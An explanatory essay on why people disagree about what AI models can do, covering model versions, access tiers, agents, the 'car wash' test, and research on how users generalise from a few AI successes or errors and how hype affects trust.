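# Why people disagree about what AI can do, and how past disappointments affect trust in new models

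## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI capability

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or computer code in response to requests. They run products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the companies replace them every few months, sometimes sooner. Some users regard them as a novelty that gets simple things wrong, while others have handed much of their daily work over to them. The disagreement is puzzling because both groups are often judging from first-hand experience.

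In a post on X in April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former senior director of AI at Tesla, described a growing gap in how people understand AI capability. He attributed part of it to which model they had tried. He thought many had used the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it settle their opinion. They share and laugh at the models' odd mistakes and hallucinations (confident false statements), although people can learn little about the best current models from free and outdated ones.

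Karpathy attributes the rest of the gap to what people use a model for. Someone can pay $200 a month for the best model on sale and still notice little change if they mostly ask for advice, search or help with writing, because the recent gains are in technical fields such as programming and mathematics. He explains this partly by how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits computer code because tests can check it automatically, whereas an essay is much harder to grade. He also says that companies put more of their people on programming because business customers pay for it.

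Karpathy compared two OpenAI products in an example that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted at length. In viral videos, ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode fumbled the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car obviously has to be. Meanwhile Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could at its highest paid level work for an hour and coherently restructure a program's entire source code. Karpathy held that both things were true, and that people who had seen only one of them were arguing past people who had seen only the other.

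A similar dispute had already taken place in February 2026. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, compared the moment with February 2020, when most people still thought concern about a new virus was overblown. As evidence, he cited his own work, in which he described an app in plain English and the AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code and tested the result. He concluded that the technology threatened any job done in front of a computer. Within two days, X's view counter showed 73 million views, though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) describes the counter as not always reliable.

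Critics objected that Shumer had been vague about which model he used and what he had built. AI researchers had also accused him in 2024 of exaggerating the performance of his own model, and he had apologised, so some readers had reason to distrust him whatever they thought of the technology. But Eadicicco's CNN report, *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, offered a simpler explanation for the split: people use different kinds of AI in different ways and call all of it AI.

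### One name, several systems

What people experience when they "try ChatGPT" depends first on the model version. When Willison asked Advanced Voice Mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, it answered April 2024. He inferred that the feature ran on a GPT-4o-era model, about two years behind. Few users would guess this, because people expect the AI that talks to be the smartest one. OpenAI replaced the feature as the default in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new voice model passes harder questions to a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, and relays the answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) show that by September this frontier model could be GPT-6 Astra. Karpathy's voice example therefore describes a product that most ChatGPT users no longer encounter.

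Two versions of a model can be only a few days apart. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it cited gains on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that the company put the model 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Early testers nonetheless complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped work before finishing. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported OpenAI's reply that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. That reply suits OpenAI, though the company also acknowledged that the experience of using the model could be better.

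A product's access tier, meaning its free or paid level, also matters because it determines which model a user gets and how much computing that model may use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users of the free tier and the cheap Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, even when they press the "Think" button for harder questions, while GPT-6 is for people on higher plans. Most people don't have a plan that includes GPT-6. Only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, according to Bisaha (2026), in *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*, although this figure excludes people whose employers pay.

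People also disagree about how much the tier matters. In Eadicicco's report, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the free tier to an inexperienced intern and the paid tier to a seasoned one. James Landay of Stanford saw no big difference, because companies keep moving advanced features to the free tier. Later events partly support Landay's view. Codex was a reason to pay in February 2026, but a later list from OpenAI includes it for free users, with a less capable model.

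The difference between a chatbot and an agent such as Codex can matter more than the price. A chatbot answers and stops. An agent is a model run in software, called a harness, that supplies tools, memory and instructions and lets the model carry out many steps on its own. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates a turning point in programming to November 2025 and credits it to the combination of the model Opus 4.5 and the harness Claude Code.

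The instructions in a harness can change results drastically, even on a trivial question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions. With no added instructions, the model never answered correctly. With a short instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding, it was right 85% of the time. Adding details about the user and the car raised that to 95%, and combining all the layers of instructions raised it to 100%. A follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the short instruction alone, but only 0% to 30% of the time when the same instruction was inside the long prompts of a working product. Users of such a product never see those prompts, so they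 would naturally blame the model for wrong answers.

### Whether only old models fail the car wash question

Karpathy's post blamed the car wash blunder on free and outdated models. Test results only partly support this. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to models and has an interest in showing that they need help. On a single try, 11 correctly chose to drive. When each model was asked ten times, only five were right every time. The five included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, while the much newer GPT-5.2 failed all ten times. Neither age nor price separates the models that passed from those that failed. The question is also not quite as easy as it looks, since only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same forced choice said drive.

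The distance in the question seems to cause the mistake. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer while the researchers altered parts of the question. Hiding or changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal, the part that requires the car, had small and inconsistent effects.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions of a similar type, such as one about carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These were strong models, though newer ones have since replaced them. The figures are a poor guide to everyday use because the team kept the questions that had made a model fail. The more useful finding is that the models could often state the relevant fact once the misleading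 framing was removed, so in those cases they had the knowledge but did not apply it.

By the end of April, Karpathy himself was telling an audience that state-of-the-art models may say to walk (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him naming Opus 4.7. If the best models also fail, out-of-date experience cannot fully explain the example, and his argument has to rely more on the uneven pattern of training.

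That unevenness has a name, the jagged frontier: AI succeeds at some tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, in a study of management consultants working with GPT-4. Karpathy's version adds a cause. The summary of his talk, which he had a model write and then posted, gives a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

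The formula has no units and is not based on measurements. It multiplies its factors, so a task gets no spike if any one of them is close to zero, however high the others are. His example is chess, at which models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He thinks this was at least partly because OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to the training text. On this view, nobody can infer from how well a model plays chess how well it will do at something else.

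### Five questions

Suppose everyone used the same version, at the same tier, in the same harness. Much of the disagreement would survive, because "how good is it?" can mean at least five things:

1. What can the model do at its best?
2. How reliably does it do it?
3. What is that worth in a particular person's work?
4. How fast is it improving?
5. Is it good for society?

A model's capability is what it can do under stated conditions, which include the version, the settings, the tools and the number of tries. Its reliability is how often it succeeds when the same or a similar task comes up again. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven runs out of ten. Someone looking at those runs could correctly say that GPT-5 can work out that the car has to be at the car wash. Someone else, who wants to build the model into a product, could also correctly say that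 nobody can count on it to do so.

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 10, the first is above 99.99% and the second is about 3%. A person who tries once and posts a screenshot has measured neither. Even ten tries give only a rough estimate of *p*, since seven successes could plausibly come from a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

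People go from asking whether AI can do one task to asking what it can do in general, without noticing the change. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took models' wrong answers to a single question as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent.

How useful a model is in someone's work depends on how reliable it is and how much effort it takes to check its output. A tool that is right seven times in ten can be very useful if a test catches the other three errors in a second, but worse than useless if each error takes an afternoon to find. Landay made a related point in arguing against Shumer: a machine can test whether code works, but many people's jobs have no comparable test. Finding out how much time a tool saves also requires trials that measure it, because users' own impressions are not enough.

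People also disagree about how fast AI is improving, and Karpathy's statements show why dates matter. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that public demonstrations and benchmark contests give an inflated sense of capability. He put artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, about ten years away (Fortune, 2025). Five months later he had not written any code in months and spoke of a "state of psychosis" over what had become possible, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). He dates the change to December 2025, when he noticed that he had stopped correcting the code that AI agents wrote. A person can be astonished by coding agents and still expect general intelligence to take a decade, so the two statements are compatible. But someone who last looked at coding agents in October was judging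 different capabilities from someone who looked in January.

Some people agree about what AI can do but disagree about what it means for society. *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026), a reply to an essay by Shumer, agrees that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but calls the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

### Karpathy's account as a hypothesis

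Karpathy based his account on what he saw in his own feed, so it is best to treat it as a hypothesis. If it is right, people whose experience comes from old or free models should rate AI lower than people who use the newest ones, and should revise their view once they use the newer models. Among people who have the best models, programmers should be more impressed than those who want help with writing or advice. Measured progress should also be faster on tasks that a machine can check.

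Giving people a stronger model and seeing whether their opinion of AI changes would be a better test of the model's effect than comparing paying and non-paying users. People who already think well of AI are more likely to pay for it, so the two groups' opinions could differ even if their models were identical.

The account also does not explain how people get from a handful of answers to a general verdict, which is a question for psychological experiments, or why someone might discount a new release because an earlier one disappointed them. Although Karpathy jokes about "AI Psychosis" among the heaviest users, he treats them as the better informed group. They do know the newest tools, but they may misjudge what those tools do for them. If measurements showed this, wider access to the best models would narrow the gap in opinion without making the opinions accurate.

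## Judging a model from a few examples

Nobody can test a language model on everything, so users ask it a few questions, see which answers are right and guess how it would do on the rest. Someone who only sees a screenshot of the car wash question has just one answer to judge from.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this guess a formal definition. Suppose a person has seen model *f* answer question *x′* and wonders about another question, *x*. The human generalization function, written *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is the probability that the person now gives to *f* answering *x* correctly. Subtracting the person's earlier belief, *b*(*x* | *f*), gives the change that the example produced:

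Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

Seeing a model succeed at one task can leave a person's opinion of some of its other abilities unchanged. Someone who watches a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident that it can do school arithmetic without changing their opinion of its knowledge of Japanese literature.

### How a better model can do worse

On a benchmark, every model faces the same questions. A model that gets right everything its rival gets right, and more besides, therefore cannot score lower. In ordinary use people pick the questions, and their picks depend on what they think of the model. Vafa and colleagues write *h*(*x* | *f*) for the distribution of questions that people choose to give to model *f*, and measure its performance in use as

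Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A better model raises *t*. But it can also shift *h*, by making people confident enough to hand it questions that it cannot answer.

In one example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries A soon finds its limit and gives it only arithmetic, so A's answers from then on are all correct. The same user sees B solve some hard problems, concludes that it can do mathematics, and gives it all three subjects. With a hundred questions in each, B gets 100 of the 300 wrong.

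Whether the user is worse off with B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. B still gives twice as many correct answers as A, but if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, B's hundred errors outweigh its hundred extra correct answers, and the user would have been better off with A, the weaker model. Vafa and colleagues also proved more generally that for any two models of this kind, provided neither gets everything right or everything wrong, the weaker model does better in use under some way of choosing questions. The proof does not show whether people actually choose questions that way.

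To find out, the team surveyed people on Prolific, where researchers pay volunteers to take part in studies. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other built from tasks that models found difficult. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. The team therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to change their estimates, and sampled more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

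People generalised in a fairly regular way. Given two pairs of questions, one that changed a belief and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time.

The team then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models for users with different degrees of caution. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user who gives a model a question whenever it seems more likely than not to succeed. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379), and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored highest (0.392).

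That reversal is small. At the 99% level, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly reflects how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. On that reading, people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and they gave Alpaca nearly the same chance. These are also BERT's estimates, each based on one earlier answer, and nobody in the survey was choosing where to use GPT-4. The figures are good evidence that people foresaw GPT-4's mistakes no better than Alpaca's, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 would serve a cautious user worse.

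### Easy failures and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute the regularity to how people judge one another. In their explanation, which they call human projection, people assume that what is hard or easy for them is also hard or easy for AI.

In the ability model, an observer assumes that whoever is doing a task has a single ability, θ, which the observer has to guess, and that each task has a difficulty, δ, which the observer can see. The chance of success, *p*(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, since almost anyone can pass it, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Designers of school tests use statistical models with the same structure.

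Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a strong performer solves 99% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, a weak performer solves 80% and 20%, and an observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. After a single result, Bayes' rule gives:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the performer is strong |
|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 5% |
| Failure on a hard task | 27% |
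| Success on an easy task | 55% |
| Success on a hard task | 78% |

This is sensible reasoning about people. It goes wrong with AI if the observer is mistaken about which tasks are easy for the AI. In the theory, an observer's estimate of a task's difficulty for AI is a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that an observer combines a vague impression of what is hard for AI with a first guess based on what is hard for people. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ is, so people with little experience of AI should project most.

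To test this, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people would be a poor predictor of how well an AI did. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, including those that almost everyone gets right.

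Participants then answered ten questions each and estimated how likely either a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) was to have answered correctly. They received a small payment if their estimates were accurate. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of people who got a question wrong, estimates fell by 6.6 percentage points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants therefore expected questions that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, though the effect was about half as large. On average they expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected it to get about 90% right on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when its actual accuracy was roughly the same at every level of difficulty.

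In the next part, participants estimated ChatGPT's chances on a hard question, saw how it had done on a different question, and estimated again. As the ability model predicts, successes raised estimates more when the question they saw was hard for people, and failures lowered estimates more when it was easy. Going by the measured slopes, a success on one of the hardest questions raised confidence about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, while a failure on an easy question lowered it only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. One reason for the smaller difference may be that the question participants had to predict was always hard, so a failure on an easy question was evidence about a less similar task.

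Posts about AI that spread widely tend to show a model failing at an easy task or succeeding at a hard one, the two kinds of result that most change an observer's opinion. Dreyfuss and Raux mention a model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry" and one that passes an MBA exam. Two people who reason identically, but have each seen a different one of these results, can end up as far apart as the 5% and the 78% in the table. Their logic is sound, but they both mistakenly treat the results as measurements of one underlying ability, when the strawberry case is mostly evidence about spelling and the exam case about exams.

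The experiments do not settle whether failures or demonstrations mislead people more. In the mathematics experiment, how hard a problem is for humans mattered more when the model succeeded than when it failed. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate that a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change a person's belief at all (46% against 32%). Both findings can be true, since a failure may get people's attention on any task, while a success impresses them only if the task looks hard.

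### All or nothing

Someone who believes in a single ability should also find it hard to use AI for only some tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux prove this for an employer who must assign an easy and a hard task to either people or an AI, and who projects human difficulty completely (λ = 1). They look for stable choices, meaning that the choice is best given the employer's belief, and the belief best fits the results of that choice.

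Suppose the employer uses AI only for the hard task and sees it beat people there. The employer concludes that the AI has more ability than people, expects it to be better at the easy task too, and hands over both. If the AI does worse than people on the hard task, the employer stops using it. Using AI for only one task is therefore never stable, even when it would be most profitable. Using it for both is stable if its overall results across the two tasks are good enough. Using it for neither is always stable, because an employer who never tries the AI sees nothing to contradict a low opinion of it.

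Complete projection is an extreme assumption, and participants in an experiment did better than the theorem would allow. In each of 60 rounds, they assigned a math problem to either a random person or an AI and saw whether their pick succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. About half of the participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to human qualities.

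Participants then chose a final policy for twenty more problems, and 55% of those with Morgan chose the best one, compared with 73% of those with the black box. Morgan's users were also more likely to give the AI all the problems (34% compared with 15%). Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a humanlike presentation makes people project more.

The result on best choices is tentative because it comes from 117 people and is barely significant (*p* = 0.046). In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this lack of improvement to participants misjudging which problems people find hard, and labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample.

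The mistake that Morgan encouraged also reduced the number of successes only slightly. On twenty problems, the best policy yields 14.4 successes on average, using the AI for everything yields 13.2, and never using it yields 10.1. Even a participant with no theory about ability could easily miss the gap between 78% and 66% in thirty noisy rounds. That would explain why some people in both groups chose badly, but not why Morgan's group did so more often.

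### Whether odd mistakes really cost more trust

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a trial with Dewey, a chatbot that parents were already using on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives sound advice about something else. The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations by hand and found five pairs of conversations in which users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but one answer was much stranger than the other. In one pair, users asked which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food.

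The 905 participants, who were parents or expecting to be, each read three helpful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. For about half of them the useless answers were reasonable mistakes, and for the rest they were strange ones. The strange answers reduced participants' estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot, but those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

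A bizarre answer from Dewey is weak evidence of how good its next answer will be, because most of its answers are useful and its matching does not rank them by what a human would find sensible. But the parents could not know that, and someone meeting an unfamiliar chatbot might reasonably take a bizarre answer as a bad sign. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. They say it could be rational for people with little else to go on to start from how a person would perform, and that learning about each task separately would take longer.

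Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern but did not. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers controlled the errors so each participant saw one, three or five, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

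Seeing more errors lowered people's bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the mathematics experiment, failing an easy problem lowered confidence by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. On a 50-cent prize, that difference is worth 2.5 cents to someone who values the prize by multiplying it by the chance of winning. Anthis and colleagues estimated a difference of about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent, so the true value could plausibly be between slightly below zero and 3 cents. They had chosen their sample size to detect a 5-cent effect. Their result rules out a large extra penalty for easy mistakes,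 but it is consistent both with no extra penalty and with one the size found in the mathematics experiment.

The average bid may also not show what people learned. Participants in the diagram study saw all ten attempts in rough order of difficulty, or in reverse, so the pattern was easy to notice. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, while someone who saw the opposite pattern could do the reverse, and their average bids might be the same. People who learn a tool's strengths this way are not projecting, or have stopped projecting. Participants in the mathematics experiment saw only one result, so they had no pattern to learn.

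Anthis and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They distinguish between whether a tool's pattern of errors matches people's expectations and whether people can see that pattern clearly. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do and relies on it without hesitation. Anthis and colleagues expect errors with no visible pattern to put people off more than errors on easy tasks, but they haven't tested this yet.

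The result also depends on what the researchers measured. Participants in the diagram study also rated how useful they expected AI to be, before and after, and errors on easy tasks lowered these ratings more than errors on hard ones (*p* = 0.036). People may think less of a tool without being willing to give up money over it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the parents changed what they did as well as what they said. However, choosing between two free links is a smaller commitment than a bid.

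The diagram study took place years after the mathematics experiment, and by then many people had heard that AI fails at simple things. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors did bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Those who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. This pattern is consistent with projection fading with experience, but it comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs to be replicated.

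### One ability or many

Projection would do less harm if people thought of AI as having many separate abilities. But in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be even more strongly correlated than a person's. In January 2023, 203 participants answered 16 sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners, so fair estimates for the two should have been similar.

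Participants who received no feedback expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more questions right than they had, but a human partner only 0.8 more. Among those who received feedback, estimates for the four topics rose and fell together far more for AI than for people, although actual performance was about equally related across topics for both. When weak AI systems did worse than expected overall, participants lowered their estimates for every topic, including mathematics and video games, where their first guesses had already been too low.

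Participants seemed to regard AI as a single general intelligence, equally good at everything. This complicates the idea of projection, because people who simply treated AI as a person would expect it to have a person's mixture of strengths, such as knowing art but not video games. Projection and the belief in general ability both lead people to extend one result too widely, but they call for different corrections. A less humanlike presentation, such as the black box, might weaken projection without changing the belief in general ability.

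It also seems at odds with the survey in which most pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. The likely reason is the range of subjects. Vafa and colleagues drew pairs at random from subjects as far apart as law and chemistry, and showed a single answer, whereas Kelly and colleagues used four kinds of quiz question and gave scores out of twelve. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics, but much less related to ability in literature. On this view, people generalise freely within what they regard as one field, but a model's strengths may not follow the same boundaries.

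Even within one field, a model's accuracy can vary greatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopia. If an American and an Ethiopian had each tested a model on the customs they knew, which is a sensible test, the American would have found it well informed about culture and the Ethiopian would have found it nearly useless.

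### Why wrong impressions last

Practice only partly corrected such impressions in the trivia experiment. Kelly and colleagues told most participants both scores after every set, and estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed little. At the end, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions out of twelve above equally accurate people, and their estimates for the separate topics still clustered too closely around the average. These were good conditions for learning, since the feedback was complete and immediate and the AI did not change.

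Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, give reasons why ordinary use is a worse teacher:

- People use the same model for very different tasks, so its successes and failures give them a noisy signal, and companies replace models before users have finished learning about them.
- People often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. Someone who ignores it may never learn what would have happened.
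- Some people believe their own case is too unusual for a machine, and discount good results for that reason.

These arguments come from earlier research, not from Qi and Wang's own model. The second is close to the stable state that Dreyfuss and Raux describe, in which a person never uses AI, and it applies mainly to sceptics. An enthusiast who uses AI for everything at least produces evidence that could change their mind, provided they check the output.

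Many people may check a model's answer only once, or not at all. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at a London university use the Copilot chatbot in a web browser. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as the chatbot's sources had not changed. Anyone who believes this has no reason to ask twice, and will assume that one lucky or unlucky answer is what the model always gives. Participants also often blamed their own wording for poor answers, which lets people keep a good opinion of the tool despite bad results.

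The laboratory studies mostly avoid this problem by telling participants which answers were correct. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) covers grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. It calls for research on tasks where correctness is a matter of judgement and users must decide whether to verify an answer.

The main part of the work by Qi and Wang takes wrong impressions as given and calculates what they cost. A worker has *C* hours in total, and spends *t*₀ hours setting up each project and *t* hours checking what the AI produced. The AI is right with probability 1 − e^(−α*s*), where *s* is its scale and α measures how much scale helps with this kind of task. Checking repairs a wrong result with probability 1 − e^(−*t*). The expected number of successful projects is then

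*C* / (*t* + *t*₀) × (1 − e^(−α*s* − *t*))

The worker knows *s* but has to guess α, and picks the checking time that would be best if the guess were right. To see what follows, take a worker with 100 hours and a set-up time of one hour, and an AI that is really right 26% of the time:

| Situation | Hours of checking per project | Projects attempted | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 | 47 | 32 |
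| Worker judges the AI correctly | 0.69 | 59 | 37 |
| Worker thinks the AI is never right | 1.15 | 47 | 36 |
| Worker thinks the AI is right half the time | 0 | 100 | 26 |

The sceptic loses little, because the AI's correct results still count even though the worker spends longer on them than necessary. The enthusiast stops checking, attempts twice as many projects as anyone working without AI, and completes fewer, which is the paradox in the title. If workers overestimate the AI by enough, a larger model can lead them to check so little that total output falls, even though the model has improved. A larger model always helps workers who underestimate the AI, though less than it could.

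The asymmetry depends on the model's assumptions. The sceptic in this model still uses the AI on every project but checks too much. Many real sceptics do not use AI at all, so they get none of the benefit. The worker in the model also lacks quick checks, such as automatic tests for code, which would reduce the harm from overconfidence.

### What depends on old models

The AI systems in most of these experiments are obsolete. The mathematics experiment used GPT-3.5, and Vafa and colleagues used their survey to score GPT-4 and other models of its time. The trivia experiment used question-answering systems that were weak even then, and Dewey chooses from prewritten answers, whereas a current chatbot would write its own. ChatGPT's 82% in school mathematics and its failures on easy questions are therefore out of date as descriptions of AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also warn against treating their figures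 as a description of the best models.

The experiments' findings about people depend much less on the model. Participants reacted to the results they saw, and would presumably have reacted the same way if a newer model had produced them. In the diagram study, the researchers chose where the errors appeared.

Whether projection still misleads people depends on how current models fail. If they failed only at tasks people also find hard, human difficulty would be a good guide and projection would do no harm. But in the tests described earlier, strong models of 2026 missed the point of everyday questions like the one about the car wash, which indicates that models still fail at some tasks people find easy. Such failures have probably become rarer, so someone who has not seen one may now be more likely to trust a model too much. In an extension of their theory, Dreyfuss and Raux predict that as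 AI improves, people who project first adopt it too late and then use it even for tasks that people still do better.

Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they came to understand language models better, and recommended collecting the same kind of data again over time. Their examples date from 2024 or earlier, before most people had used an AI agent.

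## How errors and exaggerated claims change trust

Most people hear about a new model before they use it, and much of what they hear first comes from the company that sells it. Someone who remembers earlier exaggerations may pay little attention. Whether that is reasonable depends on what they discount.

### A developer with a reputation

Suppose 30% of new models are a real leap over the previous one. An honest developer announces a leap 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't, since even honest people misjudge their own work. A hyping developer announces a leap 95% of the time in either case. Two listeners know these rates but not which kind of developer they are hearing. The trusting listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer is honest, and the sceptical listener thinks there is a 20% chance.

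If *h* is that chance, the probability of an announcement is

0.9*h* + 0.95(1 − *h*) when the leap is real, and

0.1*h* + 0.95(1 − *h*) when it is not.

For the trusting listener these come to 0.91 and 0.27, so an announcement is more than three times as likely if the leap is real. For the sceptical listener they come to 0.94 and 0.78, so an announcement carries little information. Now suppose that the announcement turns out to be false, that the developer then announces another leap, and that an independent test of the new model gives a result ten times likelier under a real leap than without one. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

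| | Trusting listener | Sceptical listener |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is honest, at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Leap is real, after the first announcement | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Developer is honest, after that announcement proves false | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Leap is real, after the second announcement | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Leap is real, after the independent test | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Neither listener reasons badly. They are 25 points apart after the first announcement because they hold different views of the speaker, and a single false announcement makes the trusting listener nearly as doubtful as the sceptic. The test brings them together again because its result doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. It would be weaker evidence if the developer had picked it.

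This developer could repair its reputation by admitting that a new model is no leap, since a hyping developer almost never does that. Truthfully announcing a leap would not repair it, because hyping developers announce real leaps too. If the developer followed its false announcement with a modest model and described it as modest, the trusting listener's belief in its honesty would rise from 0.30 to 0.88, higher than before the false announcement.

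The sceptical listener's belief in a leap never falls below 0.30 after an announcement, because 0.30 was their belief beforehand. Someone certain that the developer would announce a leap whether or not it had made one learns nothing from the announcement and should stay at 0.30. Distrust of the developer is a reason to ignore the announcement, but it isn't evidence that the model is weak. An announcement would count against a model only if the developer were more likely to claim a leap when it hadn't made one. If it announced a leap 95% of the time without one and 50% of the time with one, a listener who knew this should drop from 0.30 to 0.18. Some companies may behave this way, but this is a more serious charge than exaggeration and needs its own evidence.

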